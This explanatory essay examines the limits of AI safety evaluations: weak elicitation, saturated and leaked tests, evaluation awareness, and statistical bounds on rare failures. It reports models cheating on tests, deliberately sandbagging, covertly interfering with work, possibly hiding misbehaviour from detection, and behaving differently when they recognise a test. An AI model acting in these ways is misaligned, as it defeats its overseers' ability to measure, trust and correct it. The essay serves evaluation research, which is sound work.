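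They made a partial exception for misuse by people, because testers then need to find only what an attacker could find. That is possible in principle if the testers have something attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. But the developer then has to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights, since a thief would have the same advantages as the testers. The exception does not cover harm that a system causes by acting on its own, because the system might use abilities that no human has drawn out.

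Barnett and Thiergart also doubted that tests would give early warning. Developers hope to see a weaker "precursor" ability first, such as inserting clumsy backdoors before skilful ones, but both could appear in the same new model.

Their claim about upper bounds is logically correct, but failing a test can still be good evidence that a system lacks an ability. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the test was to reveal the ability if the system had it. Suppose the company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that its agent can write a backdoor that reviewers would miss. If the test would reveal such an ability 90% of the time, a failure lowers the probability to 9%. If the test would reveal it half the time, the probability falls only to 33%, and if the test would reveal it 5% of the time, the probability falls only to 49%. Many disputes about test results are disagreements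 about that detection rate.

The claim that evaluations give a lower bound on a system's abilities has needed a correction since 2024, because recent models often cheat. A success proves an ability only if the system did the task as intended.

### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a system's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart's main example is CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests from Meta. GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of one common type of software flaw in the tests. Researchers on Project Naptime then gave the same model better surrounding software, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts.

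Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, collected similar cases in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). In one, two teams tested the same model on part of RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. Anthropic got 0.21 from its model Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from the newer Sonnet 3.7, but METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Still, the choice of testers apparently affected the score ten times as much as the change of model did.

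An agent's measured success rate also depends on how many attempts it gets. An agent that succeeds on 10% of single attempts has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% chance of at least one success in ten. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 for one attempt at its only test of AI research ability, and later about 0.72 after recalculating the score for several attempts. Which figure an assessor should use depends on the pathway. The score for several attempts suits a case where a criminal tries to plant backdoors in ten companies and needs only one to work, while the score for one attempt suits a case where staff would switch the agent off after its first clumsy attempt.

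Weak elicitation remains a problem with newer models. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could tell a test from real use. It scored them by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. An earlier study had chosen five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and put them to every model. *EvalDetectBench* found that this approach could understate a model's score by up to 0.08, more than half of the 0.13 gap between the weakest and strongest models it tested.

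### Deliberate underperformance

A model can also score low because it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* says that Anthropic treats this as a possibility in its risk reporting. A person might instruct a model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, or the model might choose to, for example to improve its chances of release or reduce how closely it is monitored.

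Testers struggle to tell sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, apart from ordinary weakness. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some biology tests, although it was more capable in other fields. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, raises sandbagging as a general worry but has no evidence that it happened here. The lower scores could also be a side effect of training, since models sometimes get worse at one thing when developers train them for another.

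One remedy is to train the model further on the tested task, to make it perform as well as it can. Barnett and Thiergart think this might work where people can supply examples of success, such as known software flaws. This training cannot bring out abilities that humans lack, because nobody can write the examples.

### Saturated, flawed and leaked tests

A test is saturated when systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes them. If one model solves 49 of 50 tasks and the next solves all 50, the second may be slightly better or much better. A low score can be reassuring, because a model that cannot answer basic laboratory questions is unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon. A high score removes that reassurance but proves little, since answering questions is easier than doing the work. In 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 did so well on one of four biology tests that OpenAI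 called the test nearly saturated, and it matched or beat human experts on the others.

Developers do not always treat saturation consistently. For Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said it considered one biology test saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. Stein-Perlman found that for the next generation of models, Anthropic reported only that they were below the threshold and did not repeat the warning.

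Flawed test items can distort scores in either direction. If 5 of 100 tasks have a wrong answer key, a model that solves every task honestly scores 95, and a model that scores 100 has probably seen the key. Li and colleagues dropped a question from an earlier test of evaluation awareness because it assumed that real users are always human. A model that correctly recognised an automated email-sorting system as real use could lose marks for it. They also found that 11.25% of the variation in scores came from which company's model had written the real conversations, which should have had no effect. This variation was large enough to change the ranking of the models being compared.

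The companies make errors like these as well. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, acknowledges errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Anthropic thought that these errors posed no significant risk with that model, but that more capable models would require greater rigour.

OpenAI replaced a saturated hacking test partly because it feared that Astra had seen the answers. But training data can undermine a test without including its answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on invented documents about how evaluations work. The models then scored as safer on safety tests, and their written reasoning never mentioned being tested. Models learn from text on the web, which includes papers about safety tests, so publishing a description of a test may make it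 less informative even if every item stays secret.

### Cheating, and three answers for one model

METR reports a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software. METR counts a model as cheating when it gains from a bug in the test environment or does something the task forbids, instead of solving the problem as set.

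METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

An example with invented numbers shows why the answers differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks. It solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Counting the cheating as failure gives a success rate of 30%, discarding those attempts gives 3 out of 5, or 60%, and counting them as successes gives 80%. Since the time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, tasks of this length are beyond the model's horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two. Discarding attempts also leaves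 less data. METR had none left for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval runs from under two working days to more than five working years.

Counting cheating as failure gives a cautious estimate of a model's honest skill, but it is probably too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it. Counting cheating as success overstates skill at software work. Cheating is also evidence about the risk that an agent will break its restrictions, since it shows both an ability and a tendency that matter for that risk. The company assessing its code agent should therefore report separately how often the agent cheats.

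METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion may well be right, but METR based it mainly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI ability, rather than on its own test.

In the same post, METR argues that the cheating was in one way reassuring. The model misbehaved fairly openly, and OpenAI found and reported incidents of it, which suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR adds that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A clean result could therefore mean that a model behaves better or that it hides its misbehaviour better. Catching careless misbehaviour is also weak evidence that anyone would catch misbehaviour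 that a model took care to hide. METR says that settling the question would take deep access to a developer's internal systems, which tests before release do not provide.

Models other than GPT-5.6 Sol also try to cheat in tests. According to *When Your Model Games Its Own Tests* (Vaughan, 2026), every frontier model that the UK AI Security Institute tested tried to cheat in its hacking evaluations. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models exploited faults in tasks slightly more often when they reasoned for longer, though the effect varied greatly between models. METR thinks the wording of the task also changes how often models cheat, so a cheating rate is specific to the test that produced it.

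### When tests differ from real use

Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model which answers 60% of a set of security questions will probably answer about 60% of further questions from the same set. But attackers and customers bring tasks from outside that set. A test usually has a clear goal, a fixed time limit and a way to mark the result, while an engineer may ask the code agent to "sort out the billing problem" and leave it running overnight.

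OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in a safety test with how they responded in comparable real cases. All six did worse in the test, although one might expect models to behave better when someone is watching. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points and that the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

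Hsu and Arnesen suggest that the models misread the purpose of the test. When a model correctly inferred that the test measured whether it would respect a warning, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When a model thought the test measured whether it would resist malicious instructions planted in the text, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it took the warning for one of those instructions. In an experiment, telling models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the right or the wrong objective changed their success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

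The matching between tests and real cases was only approximate, and six models from one company are a small sample. Even so, the result complicates the idea that evaluations give lower bounds. A success shows that a system has an ability, but a test of propensity can overestimate or underestimate how badly the system behaves in use.

### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a system's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers measure it mainly by asking the model, reading its written reasoning for mentions of a test, or looking for signs of recognition in the network's internal activity.

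Li and colleagues, a team from LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, from both chats and agents at work, and asked each model to identify the tests. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than the company's older ones. Li and colleagues regard such scores as an upper bound on a model's awareness of being tested, since a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot it unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has yet found a way to check. The real conversations also came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's actual traffic.

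System cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, usually count mentions in the written reasoning. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) used the same method, running each model 20 times through a fictional scenario in an AI company. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) studied a different subject but used the method to check for awareness as a possible source of error.

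| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Sorting tests from real use on request | AUROC of 0.76 to 0.89 across 12 models |
| Hsu and Arnesen | Mentions of a test in the reasoning | 57% to 84% of test runs and 5% to 24% of real cases, across six models |
| Lynch and colleagues | Mentions of a possible test in the reasoning | 12 of 20 runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 5 of 20 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 0 to 2 of 20 for models from other companies |
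| *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* | Treating the task as a test in the reasoning | Under 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models |

These rates vary so much that a single figure for how "aware" a model is means little without the test that produced it. Part of the variation comes from how artificial each test looks. Models also classify some real conversations as tests. In one part of the study by Li and colleagues, the models answered "test" 41% of the time for real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 and 60% of the time for those with Gemini models. Evaluators therefore need to compare a high rate in a test with the rate in real use.

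Counting how often a model mentions being tested gives only a lower bound on how often it recognises a test, because it can recognise one without writing that down. hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, uses signals inside the network to put the rate at about 29% of scenarios. It treats the model's behaviour in the other 71% as more reliable evidence. The comparison is fair, but the internal measurement can miss cases too.

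New models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google show more awareness of being tested than earlier ones. Anthropic says that Sonnet 5 voices this awareness significantly more often than its earlier models, and OpenAI reports more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* notes much higher awareness in Google's new model, with mixed evidence on how much it affects the test results.

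### Whether recognising a test changes the result

Models' awareness of being tested matters only if they act on it, and experiments on whether they do have produced conflicting results. Knecht and colleagues, cited in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, inserted or compared thoughts about being tested in the reasoning of openly available models and found little effect on their answers. Other researchers found that such reasoning made models refuse more often or take fewer covert actions. *Value Leakage* (2026) tested whether models' own values bias their answers and found that the bias fell greatly when a single sentence told the models that the prompt was part of an evaluation.

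Hsu and Arnesen's finding about objectives may explain some of the disagreement, and *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* also suggests this. In its tests, the open model Qwen3-32B sometimes reasoned that a user was testing its ability to follow instructions, and sometimes that the user was testing its limits. It complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the first case. An evaluator who averages the two cases may see no effect, because they can cancel out.

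Lynch and colleagues found no clear link in their scenario between Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioning a possible test and secretly interfering with the work. It interfered in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible test, and in 4 of the 8 in which it did not. With so few runs, the difference could easily be chance.

Assessors may be unable to reach a conclusion if they don't know how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic document describing how an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. Reporting an inconclusive result was more useful to readers than reporting a clean one that the evaluator did not believe.

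### What testers do about these problems

Testers can try harder to draw out a model's abilities. For its June test, METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning and to a "railfree" version of the model as well as the final one. To test how well Claude Opus 5.5 could run a covert influence campaign, Anthropic used a version with reduced safety training, so that refusals would not hide its skill. Trying harder raises the lower bound that a test sets on a model's abilities and makes a failure more informative, but nobody can tell when testers have tried hard enough.

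Evaluators can also make tests more realistic. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists simulated deployment as one of its methods, though Infobae reports that OpenAI sees limits even in simulations built from real conversations. If the simulated tools return inconsistent answers, a capable model may notice. Each generation of models notices more, so a test that seemed real to the last model can look artificial to the next. Adding detail may also be the wrong fix. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that models' awareness of being tested depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario was. A convincing simulation of a company's offices and staff won't help if nobody there would give an agent that task.

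Real failures are a good source of plausible tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had built tests from incidents with a model working on long tasks inside the company. When the model improved on those tests, it also behaved more safely in real use. Most tests lack evidence that better scores go with safer behavior in use, though tests built from incidents cover only dangers that have already appeared.

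Trials with human users measure more directly how much a model helps someone. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes a trial in which experts used Claude Mythos 5.2 on two technical problems. On one, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it, and on the other 14 of 16 said the same. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. Exam questions would have missed this combination of speed and poor judgement. However, people are unreliable judges of what they could have done without help. A comparison group working without the model would measure the difference better, but even the randomised trial on biological weapons in 2025–26 left Anthropic without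 a clear answer.

In interpretability checks, researchers look inside the network for patterns of activity that go with recognising a test, then weaken them and see whether the model behaves differently. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that when Anthropic did this, Opus 4.6 became somewhat more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, with limited effects elsewhere. Ordinary tests may therefore have made the model look safer than it was. Anthropic suggests instead that suspecting a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would do the same with real criminals. Mowshowitz thinks it should not be hard to find out which explanation is true.

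The check also has technical limits. Weakening these patterns in Opus 4.6 made it mention tests less often, but had less effect on whether it recognized one without saying so. Outside testers usually cannot run this check because they lack access to commercial models' internals.

The remaining option is to compare test results with behaviour after release, as Hsu and Arnesen did. Anthropic also relies on this kind of evidence in its *Alignment Risk Update*, arguing that heavy use would have produced warning signs if earlier models had been steadily pursuing harmful goals. It gives the argument less weight for Mythos Preview, because that model was a larger advance than previous releases. It also concedes that a model that had to avoid being caught might do nothing noticeable for months, though it considers this very unlikely for its earlier, less capable models. The evidence arrives only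 after people have started using the system, so it helps most with the decision about the next model. Outsiders have begun to look at the same question. In November 2026, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a six-week project to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception.

### Whether companies' reports support their conclusions

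Stein-Perlman's main complaint in 2025 was that companies published high scores on tests of dangerous abilities and then declared their models safe without explaining why. OpenAI wrote that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices make known biological threats. It did not explain how it knew that o3, with its expert-level scores, could not yet give this help, or what result would have changed its mind. Google DeepMind shared results from six multiple-choice biology tests without comparing them to human performance. Anthropic listed thresholds for many of its tests, but mostly did not say what the thresholds meant or which tests its conclusion depended on.

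A commenter on the essay defended Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that current tests do not require a model to remember things over long periods or to keep learning, and that those abilities explain much of the gap between test scores and practical usefulness. If so, a model could beat experts on a test and still be little help to a real attacker. That may be true, but Anthropic is making the safety claim, so it should make this argument itself and give the evidence for it.

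Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) does better on this point. It concludes that the model cannot stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and it gives a reason that readers can dispute. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. On AI research, the card states that the model is far from replacing Anthropic's researchers and that internal measures do not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. External test results were consistent with this assessment.

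However, the argument about weapons depends on the assessment of the previous model, so an error in that assessment carries over. A series of modest improvements can also add up to a large one. Mowshowitz makes this objection to the card for Mythos 5.2, published two months later. He agrees that the model did not cross the weapons threshold, but complains that Anthropic does not say clearly what score would have counted as crossing it. He doubts that the method would give warning before a model crosses the threshold.

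METR's November study estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate concerned a different internal model, which Mowshowitz considers reasonably close in ability to Mythos 5.2. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Mythos 5.2 did not meet its numerical threshold for AI research. Mowshowitz argues that nobody could say so with confidence given METR's figures. Anthropic could be right, since faster research does not necessarily mean equally faster progress, but METR's range includes the threshold, so it is better evidence for uncertainty than for Anthropic's conclusion.

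Stein-Perlman's criticism still holds in part. Anthropic now explains more of its reasoning, but readers have trouble finding out what result would have led to the opposite conclusion. He also expected test results to have little effect on companies' decisions, but OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August 2026, which followed a few days of testing, are evidence against that.

### Questions to ask about a reported result

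1. Does the result concern what the system can do, or what it tends to do?
2. Which tools, how many attempts and how much time did the testers use, and could an attacker use more?
3. Was there still room for a higher score?
4. Who checked the tasks and answers, and could the model have seen them, or a description of the test, during training?
5. How often did the model cheat, and how would the result change if the testers scored cheating differently?
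6. What did the model think the test was measuring?
7. How does the model behave in comparable real cases, and how often does it suspect a test there?
8. What result would have changed the conclusion, and did the company write that down before testing?

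## Turning test results into bounds on probability

Even a test result that holds up under those questions does not give the probability of harm. Jackson and colleagues treat benchmark scores mainly as signs that an ability exists, not as measures of how likely anyone is to use it or how much damage would follow. To estimate the probability of a step in a risk pathway, the company has to count how often its code agent fails under conditions close to real use. Suppose its testers run the agent 10,000 times in a sealed-off copy of the company's systems, checking for code that would send customer records to an outsider, and find none. The agent may never write such code, or may write it too rarely to appear in 10,000 runs.

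### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the agent fails on a single run. If the runs are independent, the chance that all n of them are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers look for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

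If n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were any higher, the testers would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n, and a single failure raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n. The 95% describes how reliable the method is. The probability that this particular agent's failure rate is below the bound also depends on what the testers had reason to believe before the tests.

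After 10,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If customers use the agent 10 million times a day, that bound still allows about 3,000 failures a day. Testers need about 3 million clean runs to lower the bound to one in a million, and the agent could then still fail ten times a day.

An agent's true failure rate also has to be well below the claimed rate for it to have a good chance of proving the claim. If its true rate is one in a million, it will fail about three times on average in 3 million runs, and has only a 5% chance of no failures. To have a 95% chance of no failures, its true rate must be about 1 in 60 million or lower.

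The rule gives a bound that is too low if the runs are not independent. Testers often repeat each task many times. If they run 100 tasks 100 times each and failure depends mostly on the task, the bound is closer to 3 in 100 than to 3 in 10,000, because they have tested only about 100 independent cases. The rule also assumes that testers notice every failure. If their checks catch only half of the leaks, the bound doubles to 6/n.

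### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. Some safety-critical equipment on airliners must fail less than once in a billion hours. Such a strict limit is reasonable for a large fleet because 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure.

In 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long NASA would have to test software to confirm a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a tester running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure, or 114 years if running 10,000 copies. A single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

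Engineers had hoped to shorten the wait by fixing bugs as they found them and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs with one bug removed and on 0.08% with six removed. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough with 23 bugs removed, but finding the last of them would take 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the wait would range from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

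The wait is so long because testing finds the most frequent faults first. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. It also warns that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, so confidence in a fix requires a long run without failures afterwards. For a language model, the "fix" is usually more training, after which, strictly speaking, the testers should start counting failure-free runs from zero again.

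Another hope was redundancy, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the computer takes a majority vote. The system fails only when two versions fail together, which should be extremely rare if their failures are independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than there would be if the versions failed independently. Butler and Finelli add that ordinary testing may not reveal the problem. Suppose two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A test lasting 100 years would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure.

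Littlewood and Strigini asked what a clean record should lead someone to expect if they had no opinion about the software beforehand. After t hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another s hours is

t / (t + s)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure and only a 0.1% chance of running another million. Anyone who is confident that it will run for the million hours must therefore have been confident before the test, and needs to explain why.

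A developer might cite its record with earlier products as evidence that the next one is safe. If nothing is known about a method beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it works next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes in n attempts. For a developer whose last eight models all proved safe, this formula gives a 10% chance that the ninth is unsafe. Even that figure is optimistic, because it assumes that the ninth model resembles the other eight, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

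British nuclear guidance avoided the problem by barring assessors from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Plants therefore needed separate safety systems to reduce the risk further. The company can do the same by limiting the agent's permissions, so that safety does not depend on the agent failing at most once in a billion runs.

Many later writers took one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands as a general limit on what testing can show. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini deny that they ever proposed one. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing is practical. By then, cheaper computing had made very long tests feasible, which shifted doubt to the test environment and the "oracle", the check that decides whether an output is correct.

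For AI developers, checking test results is harder than running the tests. Unlike an aircraft, a code agent can do a day's work in minutes, and the company can run thousands of copies at once, so it may be able to afford 3 million runs. But if an engineer needs 15 minutes to check each result for a hidden leak, checking them all will take about 400 years of full-time work. The company will probably use another AI model to do the checking, and if that model cannot recognise one kind of leak, more runs will not reveal it.

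### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Most tests record only whether a run passed or failed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more from each test by measuring how close it came to failing. Since its answers vary by chance, a model may refuse a dangerous request thousands of times and then comply. The team, most of whom worked at Anthropic, define a request's "elicitation probability" as the chance that a randomly drawn answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Their method works as follows:

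1. Take a sample of requests, such as 1,000, like those the model will receive in use.
2. Estimate each request's elicitation probability, either by drawing many answers or by reading off the probability that the network gives to one particular bad answer.
3. Keep the ten highest values.
4. Fit a straight line to them on a suitable scale, and extend it to the number of requests expected in use.

The scale comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies extreme events such as record floods. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). If the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, one of the three standard distributions for extremes, the top score among n requests rises linearly with the logarithm of n. Each tenfold increase in requests then shrinks −ln p for the riskiest request by the same factor.

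For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. On a base-10 scale, −log p has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third, the forecast is:

| Number of requests | −log₁₀ p for the riskiest request | Its chance of a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
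| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 1 in 15 |

A tester who tried each of the first 1,000 requests once would almost certainly have seen no failures, and would have had no warning of the last row.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with the riskiest request among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When the team used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were that close.

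The average error across all settings was much larger, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

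The team also tested whether models would choose power-seeking and similar actions in multiple-choice questions, under 100,000 different sets of standing instructions. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. But the average error was 0.14 on questions where no instructions in the sample had made the model favour the bad choice, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

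These results support using the method to forecast one to three orders of magnitude beyond the size of a test. Jones and colleagues could check the forecasts only at sizes they could test directly, so nobody knows whether the line remains straight out to billions of requests. Most of their experiments on dangerous substances measured the probability of one particular answer or keyword, although a model can give the same dangerous information in many ways. The forecasts also depend on only ten values, which vary from sample to sample.

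The assumption most likely to fail is that test requests and real requests come from the same population. Attackers change their requests when they see what works, and customers find new uses. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) finds that forecasts come out too low when real use includes a rare kind of input missing from the test set, whereas random noise usually makes them too high. It proposes training a model to make its worst failures easier to forecast. During training, developers repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small "test" part and a large "use" part and measure how well the first predicts the second. This could make forecasts more accurate, but both parts come from the same set, so a kind of input missing from the whole set will still cause surprises.

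Another approach measures rare failures on a given request more efficiently. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, draw answers from an unsafe version of the model, which misbehaves often, and then weight each answer by how likely the real model would be to write it. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the real model is 2,000 times less likely to write each of them. The estimated rate for the real model is then

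(100 / 500) × (1 / 2,000) = 1 in 10,000

Angell and colleagues report that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of about this size. By the rule of three, 500 clean runs of the real model would show only that the rate was below 3 in 500. But their estimate will be too low if the real model fails in ways that the unsafe version rarely does.

This research began with much smaller models. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared methods for estimating probabilities too small to measure by random sampling, and got the best results by searching for inputs that trigger the rare output. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) examines how to score such estimates when the true probability is as low as one in a billion. Its scoring rule gives a finite penalty to an estimate of zero, and can penalise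 underestimates more than overestimates.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) tested ten openly available models and two leading commercial ones for extreme use of computing resources. The estimated probabilities varied substantially across models and sets of prompts, so an assessor should not apply a bound from one model or group of users to another. The paper also points out that searching for the worst prompts shows how a model can fail but not how often it will, since ordinary users may never write those prompts.

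### When the tests may not represent real use

All these methods assume that the tests resemble real use in the ways that matter. This assumption may be false, for instance because the agent recognises a test or customers give it unfamiliar tasks. The company can include this doubt in its estimate.

After 10,000 clean runs, someone who started with no opinion would expect a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000. (This is the mean estimate, so it is lower than the 95% upper bound of 3 in 10,000.) Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the agent behaves differently in use and fails 1% of the time. The mean rate becomes

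0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0006, or about 6 in 10,000.

More tests of the same kind hardly help. A million clean runs would reduce the first term almost to zero, but the second term would remain, leaving the mean at 5 in 10,000. Halving the doubt about whether the tests represent real use, from 5% to 2.5%, would lower the mean to 3.5 in 10,000 with no extra runs.

Over 100,000 code changes a year, the company should expect about 10 failures if the tests represent real use and about 1,000 if they do not. It should tell its managers both figures, because the mean of 60 failures describes neither case.

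A small amount of supervised real use can quickly distinguish the two cases. An agent that failed 1% of the time in use would have less than a 1% chance of completing 500 real changes without a failure, while one that failed 1 in 10,000 times would have a 95% chance. After 500 changes without a failure, the 5% doubt falls to about 0.04% and the mean rate returns to about 1 in 10,000, a larger reduction than 990,000 extra tests would have produced.

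This works only for a difference that appears early and often. If the agent misbehaves only when it finds the password to the payroll system, 500 ordinary changes won't reveal the problem. How the agent behaves for one group of people is also weak evidence of how it will behave for another. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that the same operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to use tests at one site to predict its reliability at the other.

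### The chance that the argument is wrong

The 5% doubt concerned one assumption, but an estimate can be wrong for many reasons, including some that the assessor has not thought of. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examine the chance that the argument or calculation behind an estimate is itself wrong, which is called model uncertainty here. When an expert reports a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, they argue, that is only the chance if the expert's argument is sound. The overall chance is

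P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound, and the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose an argument that looks solid gives a risk of one in a billion. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it has a serious flaw, and if it does, the risk is 1 in 10,000. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.0001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0000001, or about 1 in 10 million.

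This is a hundred times the original figure, and 99% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Ord and colleagues use 1 in 1,000 for both added terms in their example, which gives about one in a million. The correction matters mainly for very low estimates. If the original estimate is 10%, allowing for a flaw in the argument might change it to 10.001%.

Serious flaws are common enough to justify a figure like 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that if every journal examined papers as closely as the top journals do, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted. Hospital staff know that a mistake can kill, yet they get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases.

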